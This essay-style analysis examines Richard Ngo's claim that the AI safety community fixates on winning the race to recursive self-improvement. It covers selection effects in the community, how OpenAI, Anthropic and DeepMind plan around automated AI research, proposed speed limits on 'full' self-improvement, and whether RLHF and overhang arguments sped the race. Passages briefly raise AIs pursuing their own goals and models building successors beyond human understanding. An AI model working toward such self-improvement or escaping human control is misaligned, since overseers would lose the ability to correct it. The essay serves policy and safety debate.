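People can have good reason to share the terms of a debate. Ten doctors who disagree about a patient's chances may all be right that the patient has the disease. Rao's criticism holds only if people share a particular assumption that they ought to doubt. For Ngo, that assumption is that whoever gets ahead in RSI will stay ahead and end up deciding the future. McLean asked about takeoff and catastrophe, and the summit organisers asked about risk, dates and resources. Neither asked whether a lead in RSI would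 be decisive, so the best evidence on what safety researchers think doesn't show whether they share the assumption, as Ngo's argument requires.

### How people come to agree without being made to

Selection alone can produce a surprising amount of agreement, without anyone changing their mind or being punished for disagreeing. Suppose 1,000 students hear the arguments about AGI and 200 find them convincing. Half of those 200 apply for a safety fellowship, as do one in fifty of the other 800. That makes 100 believers and 16 doubters, so 86% of the applicants share the outlook. If the fellowship accepts a fifth of the believers and a tenth of the doubters, perhaps because the believers' plans make more sense to the people reading them, the share rises to about 93% among those accepted.

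Some effective altruists say that in their own movement's AI safety work, people who feel the urgency join, become senior, set research agendas and fund work that fits their outlook, which newcomers then pick up from them. In *aog's Shortform* on LessWrong, aog calls views on AGI "suspiciously correlated" and suspects that many people absorb them from friends and popular writing instead of working them out. He thinks this happens with other topics too, since most people can't build a worldview from nothing. He cites the research group Epoch as a healthy alternative and credits it with developing its own intellectual culture.

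Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community with overlapping funders and social circles. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a funder with roots in effective altruism, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder. A small circle of like-minded donors pays for much of the training of new alignment researchers. Many people in the community live in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, where their colleagues are often also their friends or partners. Alex Altair, who had recently been hiring for a research team, said it was "so much easier" to hire someone he already knew, because he would have to vet a stranger.

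All of this can happen in good faith. Vetting strangers takes time, and people who expect AGI soon feel they have little of it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that publishing at even the fastest conferences takes about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years anywhere else. A belief in short timelines can therefore go unchallenged, because the people who hold it think outside review is too slow to be worth having.

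The AI Alignment Forum comes closest to Ngo's definition of a fake field. Working professionally on alignment isn't enough to become a member. A researcher also has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. It's reasonable for a forum to filter its members, but here admission depends partly on a researcher's ties to the community.

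Academics also contributed to the separation. Until recently, most of them considered alignment "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Because academics didn't take the community seriously, it had to find money, journals and friends elsewhere, which explains much of its insularity without invoking a memeplex.

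Agreement can also come from the evidence. If 59 people see the same systems improve quickly and all bring their dates forward, their answers will converge, as they should. In 2026, Clark reported that about 1,337 employees of rival AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. He linked their request to recent "warning shots", which people outside the safety community could also see.

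If the community's views come from evidence rather than selection, people with no friends in the community should be moving towards the same views, and the community should push back its predicted dates for AGI when progress disappoints. Transformer reports that alignment is now a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students and that applications to MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, have risen roughly twentyfold in three years. But students follow money and prestige as well as evidence. A better test would be to put the summit survey's question about AGI, in the same month as that survey, to a few hundred equally expert people who have never taken a grant or a job from anyone in the community.

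### Is moral standing at stake?

The evidence of penalties for dissent is mostly testimony. Ngo has described his own fear of alienating people. Effective altruists who criticise the prevailing outlook say that people who hold it tend to see anyone who disagrees as ignorant of the arguments, biased, in denial or even evil. Field (2025) remarks in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the online debate has begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" as the usual insults. Name-calling between camps can make people more reluctant to disagree with their own side, but nobody has counted how many kept quiet for that reason.

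There is also evidence that the community's thinking is less uniform than Ngo says. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the community's largest funder, ran a contest for essays challenging its own views on AI, and gave prizes to entries that were more sceptical of the risks than its staff were. In a comment under *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, an organiser added that the funder had no single view and that other employees might have picked other winners. Open Philanthropy would be unlikely to fund such a contest if it punished doubt. However, the organiser also said that the winning entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton". Rao would probably recognise this pattern, but the same thing would happen if the judges read the essays fairly and found them unconvincing.

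Ngo has also been in a dispute about open inquiry, over politics rather than AGI. Resolution, a new alignment organisation, had raised $160 million from Coefficient Giving, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. In 2026 it offered Ngo a research job, then withdrew the offer because it feared his public political opinions would make it harder to hire others. Ngo said the withdrawal violated a commitment to free and open inquiry that research leaders ought to uphold. Defenders of the decision said an employer could reasonably worry about how colleagues, recruits and funders would react to him.

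### The part of the community the claim fits

Ngo's description is least accurate for the wider research field. One safety researcher, responding to the effective altruists' self-criticism, said it didn't match the people at the February conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). In his experience, they think catastrophe is likely enough to work on but not certain, and they also worry about war, inequality, pandemics and the climate. The critic agreed and said the complaint had been only about effective altruists who work on AI safety.

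The claim best fits that narrower group and the rationalists. They share funders, forums and often houses, and they largely agree that AGI is coming within about a decade and matters more than almost anything else. Selection seems to explain this agreement at least as well as fear of losing moral standing does, and they still disagree widely about how dangerous AGI is and what to do. They may be a minority of the people who think about AI safety, but they have much of the money and train many of the recruits. One respondent to the summit survey thought that most existing safety fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs", and considered this fine but not enough. If fellowships do work this way, their graduates probably bring the group's outlook into the companies.

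## Do people at the AI companies plan around recursive self-improvement?

Ngo thinks many people at Anthropic, some at OpenAI and a few at Google DeepMind hold the one-ring view. Since his June post, OpenAI and Anthropic have published a good deal about their plans, much of it about RSI. This only partly settles whether he is right, because a company can expect AI to take over AI research, and even organise its research around that for ordinary business reasons, without believing that whoever gets there first will control the future. The reasons people at the companies give therefore matter more than the plans.

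### OpenAI

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said OpenAI could plausibly have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust of our research program", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built its AI research intern on time. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI chose the target, wrote the definition and measured the result, so its success is less impressive than it sounds. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the agents mostly write code, run evaluations, fix infrastructure and monitor training runs, while people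 decide what needs doing. The 2028 target is much harder because the automated researcher would set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

The plan already seems to affect hiring. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks (*Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors*). The reporter warned the young AI researchers queuing at the company's conference booth that OpenAI internships would probably be scarce.

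The best evidence for Ngo comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, because he describes a decision about where research effort goes, while roon described only a feeling that other things were distractions. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses its research on RSI because it is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He thinks OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with more effort, but it doesn't make this a priority because RSI and automated alignment research are more urgent.

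But his reason is about staying competitive, and he has used it before. Around 2017, he writes, OpenAI concluded that computing power drove progress in AI. It sought far more than it had planned to, believing this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. Many firms that expect to do well in second place also bet on whatever drives progress in their industry. Wanting to influence AGI's effects goes further than that, but it falls well short of believing that one company will control the future.

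Pachocki also says that greatly accelerating AI research may be the wrong thing for the field to do collectively. He writes that the "idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the companies have shared safety standards. His position is like that of a firm that moves fast but would prefer everyone to be careful. Firms have that preference both when the winner takes everything and when each is only matching the speed it expects of the others, so we can't tell from his essay how large he thinks the prize is.

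He comes closest to the attitude Ngo criticises when discussing defence. He thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for protection against other AI systems, including agents that pursue their own goals. This makes the danger of AI a reason to build it sooner. The argument may well be correct for computer security, where attackers and defenders can use the same model to find flaws. But it never gives a company a reason to stop, because every new model creates a need for a better one to defend against it.

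Pachocki lists three aims for OpenAI: managing the next period of AI progress by building an automated researcher, delivering scientific and economic benefits, and giving everyone a personal AGI. Of these, he writes only about the automated researcher, which he considers "by far the most urgent", and he doesn't say how much of the company's computing power goes to each aim. He can evidently imagine new therapies, material abundance and happier lives, but he treats them mostly as things that come after the transition, which is the two-stage thinking Ngo complains about.

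Altman has made similar remarks. Fortune (2026) reported that he said in July that, for the first time in more than a decade, he had thought about "what is the next thing" after superintelligence. He can't have meant this quite literally, since his 2025 blog post "The Gentle Singularity" had described life with such systems. In a 2026 post, he compared the wish to control AGI to a ring of power, so at least one of the people Ngo means to describe with that image was familiar with it.

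TechRadar also quotes Altman as saying that power could be held by "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" or spread among people. A personal AGI for everyone might spread it to some extent. But a company could give everybody access to its latest model and still be the only one deciding how to build the next, which is the power that counts on the one-ring view.

OpenAI employs some people to think about other questions. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) presents a new Strategic Futures team, which asks how free society should be restructured to preserve individual rights and agency. This question about constitutions and institutions would need an answer even if no company ever pulled ahead. The team is small, and its blog posts express only their authors' views, so its existence is modest evidence against Ngo's argument.

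### Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He said this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. By May, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*.

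Amodei responded by calling for a slowdown. He wanted AI companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have, democratic governments and companies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and the United States to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments too. He had thought earlier proposals for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, but that researchers can learn a great deal from those of 2026.

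On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation including a speed limit to prevent "full" RSI, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait itself. It had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers anyone would need to copy it) and improve its alignment.

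Postponing the training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is so short because Anthropic's research and development continue while the training run waits.

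The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if the company repeated it for each new frontier model, because it would then slow the feedback from one model to the next. Lifland puts the median delay at about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. The longer wait that Amodei wants governments to impose would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, but it would be surprising if the ranking of the measures were wrong, since slowing the feedback should matter more than holding up a single training run.

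Some readers doubted that the pause was real. A LessWrong commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that lying so publicly would risk exposure by a whistleblower. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. A newly listed company benefits from a reputation for care, but it also benefits from releasing its next model on time.

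Amodei's reasons for not going further than the pause suggest that the contest over RSI still shapes his thinking. He says stopping would be "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Amodei's proposals are harder to fit into Ngo's account. Someone who thought RSI would bring great power, and wanted that power, would be unlikely to ask for a law against completing RSI. A suspicious reader could answer that a waiting period protects whoever is already ahead, since a two-month lead is still two months if every company waits 90 days. But a two-month lead matters less when progress is slower, so the rule would still shrink the leader's advantage. Amodei seems to agree with the people Ngo criticises about what matters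 most in the next few years, but to disagree with many of them about whether anyone should win the race to RSI.

The LessWrong commenter RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally with an example. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the technology quickly, but only 60% if somebody else does. Stopping would then seem to make a good outcome less likely. But the example leaves out how Anthropic's presence affects everyone else. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of coming first, competing raises the chance of a good outcome by less than seven percentage points. If having one more strong competitor makes all the companies hurry, and this lowers the chance by more than seven points, Anthropic would do more good by leaving.

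Amodei's answer is a "Race to the Top", in which a company that behaves responsibly attracts talented people and pushes its rivals to copy it. He says this "does not mean rushing to build safe AI faster than others". But he concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads this as admitting that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which he thinks is not worth doing because even the top is inadequate. Whether it is worth doing depends on how much each kind of race influences competitors. Amodei gives anecdotes about recruitment as evidence of the good influence, but he has no comparable way of measuring the harm.

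On 8 September, four days before Amodei's first essay on pacing came out, the pretraining researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had come from OpenAI in search of a more cautious approach, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). He accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) summarises his argument that the safety work is real but inadequate, and that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they think a competitor will go faster if they stop.

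Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem.

Their exchange supports Ngo on one point, since Coxon had seen people at two companies use the fear of rivals as a reason to keep going. But a researcher could accept that reason simply by distrusting rivals, even while expecting several companies to share the future. It also matters that two people with much the same view of the danger acted differently. Coxon believed that self-improving superintelligence was close and decided to have no part in building it, roughly as Tolkien's wiser characters refuse the ring.

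RSI is also part of the companies' safety plans. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that propose ideas and run experiments on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers at this. Pachocki likewise wants OpenAI's automated researcher to work on alignment. So even someone at these companies who cares only about safety has a reason to want automated research soon, which may explain some of the narrowness Ngo objects to. But this doesn't give them a reason to want their company to have it first, because an alignment method is useful to whoever adopts it.

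### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's founders used to describe their plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. As stated, that plan puts off the good part of the future until after the important contest, but the company didn't wait. In 2020 AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, largely solved a fifty-year-old problem in biology, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Biologists can use the predicted structures no matter who is ahead in recursive self-improvement, and even if nobody ever achieves it. DeepMind also builds models that forecast the weather and control robots.

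DeepMind also works on automating AI research. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent it announced in 2025, found ways to run Google's data centres more efficiently and to speed up the training of the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve runs on. This is an early and limited form of RSI. So DeepMind and OpenAI may differ only in emphasis, or in how openly their leaders talk about RSI.

Ngo claimed only that a few people at DeepMind hold the one-ring view, and that would be true of almost any large AI company. AlphaFold is evidence against the stronger claim that belief in AGI stops people from doing useful things along the way. Hassabis has believed in AGI for as long as anyone in the industry, and he still spent years working on proteins. But he did so inside a very profitable company, and a start-up that has to persuade investors every year may find it harder to be patient.

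### What they might do anyway

AI that can write software is one of the industry's best products and also the main tool for automating AI research. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and little more than a year later Claude was writing most of the company's own code. A firm interested only in revenue would also have built a coding agent, so the effort that AI companies put into these agents is weak evidence that they plan around recursive self-improvement.

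Even OpenAI's neglect of mathematics is ambiguous evidence that it plans around RSI. Pachocki says the reason is urgency about RSI, and he is in a position to know. But few customers pay for new theorems, and a purely commercial company would probably also rank them below tools that make its own staff more productive.

Anthropic's 14-day rule is more revealing, because commercial motives don't explain it very well. It restricts how the company's researchers may use a new model to improve the next one, while other rules cover selling the model. Amodei evidently takes RSI seriously as a special risk, one that using a model for AI research poses and selling it to a bank doesn't. But people could agree with him about that whether or not they hold the one-ring view.

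Ordinary ambition also explains a lot of what executives write, since telling investors and recruits that your research will soon accelerate itself is good for business. But when somebody like Hubinger says that his company's employees may be helping to kill everyone, the simplest explanation is that he believes it, because saying so is not so obviously good for business.

### What the staff believe

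Executives' essays show what the companies want people to think and, often, how they allocate resources, but they are a poor guide to the private opinions of several thousand employees. The broadest evidence of those opinions comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from AI company employees about pacing automated AI research. The signatories wanted the option of a pause but, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, did not ask for an immediate one.

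Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the evening of 28 July with each company's staff count on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Staff | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

The order matches Ngo's ranking of many, some and few. If some of the Google signatories work outside DeepMind, DeepMind's true share is even lower. But the letter is an awkward measure of the belief he describes, because the signatories were worried about AI research accelerating out of control and wanted somebody to be able to slow it down. An employee who hoped to win the contest might well have refused to sign. The shares may also reflect how many friends the organisers had at each company.

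It is also hard to tell from the percentages what share of researchers signed, because LinkedIn's totals include sales staff and lawyers. If a third of Anthropic's staff were researchers and only researchers signed, about 29% of them would have signed on the first day. The overall share was only 4%, but Mowshowitz noted that it was far higher among the industry's biggest names.

Official approval may also have raised the number of signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It takes little courage to sign a letter your chief scientist has signed. Even so, by the count in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, which suggests that a fair number of employees still saw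 some risk in signing.

Six weeks after Ngo accused him of an imagination issue, roon signed the request for ways to slow down RSI. RSI had made everything else feel like a distraction to him, which is consistent with wanting to slow it down, since a person can be preoccupied with something because it frightens him. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI and had defended concern about AGI in his reply to Ngo, wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to coordinate to slow down. His colleague Geoff Penington said he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

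Other comments don't share a single outlook. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures" in which many superintelligences coexist, which is close to the opposite of the one-ring view. Laura Weidinger of Google compared AI with electricity, which transformed the world without giving anyone control of it, while Gao compared it with a runaway nuclear chain reaction. These analogies are weak evidence of a difference between the companies, because they come from two people who chose to comment, out of more than 25,000 who could have.

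No published survey seems to have asked a representative sample of employees at the three companies whether they think control of RSI will decide the future, or what they would work on if they didn't think so. Ngo's "many" at Anthropic could therefore mean a few hundred people or several thousand. If it means a few hundred senior researchers and executives, persuading a small number of them could change what the company does. If it means most of the staff, a chief executive who changed his mind would still have to persuade thousands of employees, or lose some of them to a rival whose leaders still held the old view.

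## Did safety advocates start the race between AI companies?

In his June post, Ngo argues that Satya Nadella at Microsoft, Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Sundar Pichai at Google took AGI seriously only because OpenAI forced them to. He claims that if people worried about AGI had not founded OpenAI, the big companies would still have competed over AI, but more mildly.

Ngo gives most of his evidence in *What just happened?*, the second of his August essays. The essay is more useful for learning who did what than for judging what would have happened otherwise. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, asked in the comments for a careful estimate of whether alignment research had made things worse overall. Ngo answered that this would require evaluating counterfactuals that he didn't think anybody could evaluate reliably. His June claim about the three chief executives is also a counterfactual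 of this kind.

### The founders

When MIRI was still named the Singularity Institute, it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, the year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis used the trip to meet Peter Thiel, who was funding the institute and became one of DeepMind's first investors. Legg was an early LessWrong commenter who had given talks warning about the risks of AGI.

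Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI that December. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million.

The founders were soon worrying about one another. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman emailed Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed partly to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could become the dictator, but pointed out that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI would let Musk become one. In a 2017 journal entry that came out in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman looked ahead to a time when they would "remember the days when enemy was just DM", meaning DeepMind. Dario Amodei and several colleagues then left OpenAI and founded Anthropic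 in 2021, giving OpenAI the same kind of rival that it had been to DeepMind.

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable would discuss the idea, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a motive to embarrass Yudkowsky, who was by then telling everyone that companies like OpenAI would kill them all. But the private emails from 2015 and 2017 broadly support Altman's account.

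These documents are strong evidence that fear of AGI, and of who would control it, helped create all three companies, but weaker evidence that the companies depended on that fear. Hassabis and Legg already wanted to build AGI when they met Thiel, and might have found another investor. Open Philanthropy's $30 million mattered to OpenAI as a non-profit in 2017, but Microsoft invested $1 billion two years later.

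### Human feedback and ChatGPT

The central technique in Ngo's account of this history is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Training then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, his colleague Geoffrey Irving, and Jan Leike at DeepMind wanted RLHF as a first step toward scalable oversight, their main interest. Scalable oversight means ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, for instance by having two AIs argue in front of a human judge. *What just happened?* describes how work on RLHF grew while work on scalable oversight mostly didn't. After early experiments on simulated agents, researchers applied RLHF to language models in a series of papers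 that ended in early 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled work on scalable oversight, and neither got very far. He thinks somebody who cared only about making models more capable, and could see what was coming, would have done nearly the same work.

Human feedback is of little use on a model that can barely write. GPT-1 was mainly the project of Alec Radford and Sutskever, but Amodei pushed to scale it up to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, partly because he thought alignment research needed stronger models. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough for "a really meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving later recalled that the team struggled for a while to get language models to obey instructions and then decided to make the models stronger. Amodei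 later led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips. Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

By 2021 John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, was working on WebGPT, which let a model browse the internet. Ngo, who had just joined the company, remembers Schulman arguing that it counted as an alignment project, roughly because a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers motivated by alignment joined him. Someone who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team commented under Ngo's essay that he had told everyone involved at the time that Schulman's argument was obviously bad. A researcher from the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code, along with techniques from InstructGPT.

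OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it grew faster than any previous product. Ngo doesn't remember what safety argument, if any, the team gave for the launch. He expects they thought somebody else would do it if they didn't. But by his account, those most likely to do it were another group who said they were working on alignment.

### The same steps at DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind had been taking a different approach. Its few serious believers in AGI thought an AI would need some kind of body to become intelligent, if only a simulated one. Legg had set up a safety team and a secretive "AGI team", which some of Ngo's friends there called the danger team. For a while the AGI team was building a huge virtual world named Gaia, where agents were to learn intelligence by hunting and eating each other. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. The company paid little attention to GPT-1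 or even GPT-2, which its senior scientists regarded as engineering.

Then Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. Hassabis thought language was of limited value to a system with no experience of the world. Irving argued that people have already put their experience of the world into what they write. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sparrow's developers presented it as alignment research, and it contributed to Gemini, Google's main model. Hassabis had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but he later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

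Some people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than the reinforcement learning the company was known for, in which agents learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. Ngo finds this hard to reconcile with the fact that safety researchers at all three companies went on to pioneer RLHF, which applies reinforcement learning to language models. He argues that people who were really afraid of reinforcement learning would not have done this. That doesn't quite follow, because someone could sensibly fear an agent that learns everything by trial and error but be fairly relaxed about adding a little of the same training to a model that has mostly learnt from human writing.

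Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described an attempt to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. No such general assistant existed, so the company had to build one before it could align it. The paper argued that the lack of a highly capable general system had been a good excuse for not tackling alignment directly, but that language models had removed this excuse. Ngo calls it "ironic to the point of absurdity" to describe building Claude's predecessor this way. Anthropic's next assistant paper used human feedback much as InstructGPT and Sparrow did.

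The irony depends on hindsight, though. Researchers need an assistant to study whether it will deceive people, just as aircraft engineers needed aeroplanes to learn much about crashes. But that research didn't require building a more capable assistant than anyone else's, which is roughly what Anthropic was competing to do by 2023.

### Pessimization

Ngo calls this pattern pessimization. The alignment community said it would advance alignment faster than capabilities, and he thinks it mostly did the reverse. Like "optimization", the word describes a push in some direction that may stop short of the extreme, so he doesn't mean that the community achieved the worst possible result.

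Ngo argues that judging an action by its effect on a distant outcome requires guessing what would happen without it. There are so many possible guesses that a clever person can usually find one in which the well-paid, prestigious job is also the helpful one. He says others might have caught this, but the community had strong norms of assuming good faith and was afraid of criticising powerful people. Ngo can find no public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there, and says that he himself and most of the other alignment researchers at the company did no better.

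One reader argued that to "pessimize" something should mean leaving it worse off than if you had done nothing. His example was animal welfare, which would be further along if every effective altruist worked on it, though nobody would say that those who chose to work on AI had pessimized it. By his standard, the AI safety community has pessimized alignment only if alignment would be in better shape, at today's level of AI capability, had none of the community's members ever existed, which he doubted. Another reader thought it fairer to compare the community's actions with what it could easily have done instead, such as refusing to work on capabilities at all. The two comparisons lead to different judgments of the community, and Ngo doesn't choose between them in his essay.

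A LessWrong commenter offered Ngo a more mundane explanation of the pattern, which is that advancing capabilities was much easier than advancing alignment, especially while the models were weak. The commenter added that telling people AGI is important will inevitably lead some of them to race towards it, either because the warnings don't convince them or because they think winning will give them the influence to make AI safe. If so, it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake, since there may have been no better option. This is a good answer to the charge of self-deception, but it concedes almost all of Ngo's causal claim, because it accepts that some people joined the race as a result of the warnings.

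### The overhang argument

Many people at the companies thought that going faster now would make things safer later. If AI stays weak for years only because few people are working on it, while chips keep improving, capabilities will jump when everyone notices and puts money and cheap computing into it all at once. The unused potential that builds up in the meantime is called an overhang. By this reasoning, it is better to use up the overhang early, which leaves less for a sudden leap when the systems are becoming dangerous.

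A simple model shows what must be true for the argument to hold. In the model, AI becomes dangerous when the largest training run uses 1,024 times as much effective computing power as the first one. The computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, whatever anyone does. Spending starts either now or in four years, when the same money buys four times as much.

| When spending starts, and how it grows | Danger level reached | Time for the last eightfold increase |
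|---|---|---|
| Now, doubling every year | Year 6.7 | 24 months |
| Year 4, doubling every year | Year 9.3 | 24 months |
| Year 4, quadrupling every year | Year 7.2 | 14 months |
| Now, doubling every year, but early success makes chips improve every year instead of every two | Year 5 | 18 months |

If late money arrives at the same pace as early money would have, waiting four years delays dangerous AI by more than two and a half years without shortening the final stretch. The overhang argument requires something like the third row, where investors spend so quickly after the wait that dangerous AI is delayed by only six months and the final stretch is much shorter. Ngo worries about the case in the last row, where the early start attracts investment in chips themselves. The world then gets dangerous AI sooner and passes through the final stretch faster than if everyone had waited and then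 spent at the ordinary pace.

Christiano wrote that avoiding RLHF would leave people underestimating AI for longer, and that the change would be more abrupt when they realised their mistake. He also wrote that he would much rather see the decisive training runs cost $10 billion than $1 billion.

According to *What just happened?*, the argument failed because people applied it to each input in turn. Those who sped up algorithms assumed that chips would be the limit, and those who sped up investment or public awareness assumed it was something else. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the assumed limit is whatever nobody in AI safety has started working on yet. Safety advocates in Washington have even worked to get visas for AI researchers.

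The supply of chips was the best remaining candidate for a limit. Then AI investment accounted for 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Ngo remembers Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help relieve the compute overhang. When Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have increased any such overhang, he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives.

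He also points out that many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take a software-only intelligence explosion seriously. If they are right, he argues, the people who sped up software to use up spare hardware brought that explosion closer.

A reader who defends the overhang argument replied that nobody had ever denied that progress now brings the explosion forward. The argument was that the explosion should go more slowly if it starts in a world with fewer chips. That seems right, and Ngo's point about software doesn't refute it. But someone else in the thread noted that the explosion now looks most likely to arrive just as spending on chips is rising most steeply, so the effort to use up the overhang was about as badly timed as possible. The defender also conceded that impressive demonstrations can attract more hardware investment and so undermine the argument. One reader who used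 to find the argument extremely convincing wrote that delaying the language model boom by four years probably wouldn't have made later progress much faster.

It may therefore be too strong to say the argument collapsed. The argument requires that later investment arrive much faster than early investment, and that early success not speed up progress on chips. The second condition has plainly failed since 2022.

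### Christiano's defence

Unlike most of the people in this history, Christiano has written a retrospective on his work, which covers RLHF. He argues that the method mattered little to ChatGPT's success, and that the effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had instead trained the model to imitate good conversations.

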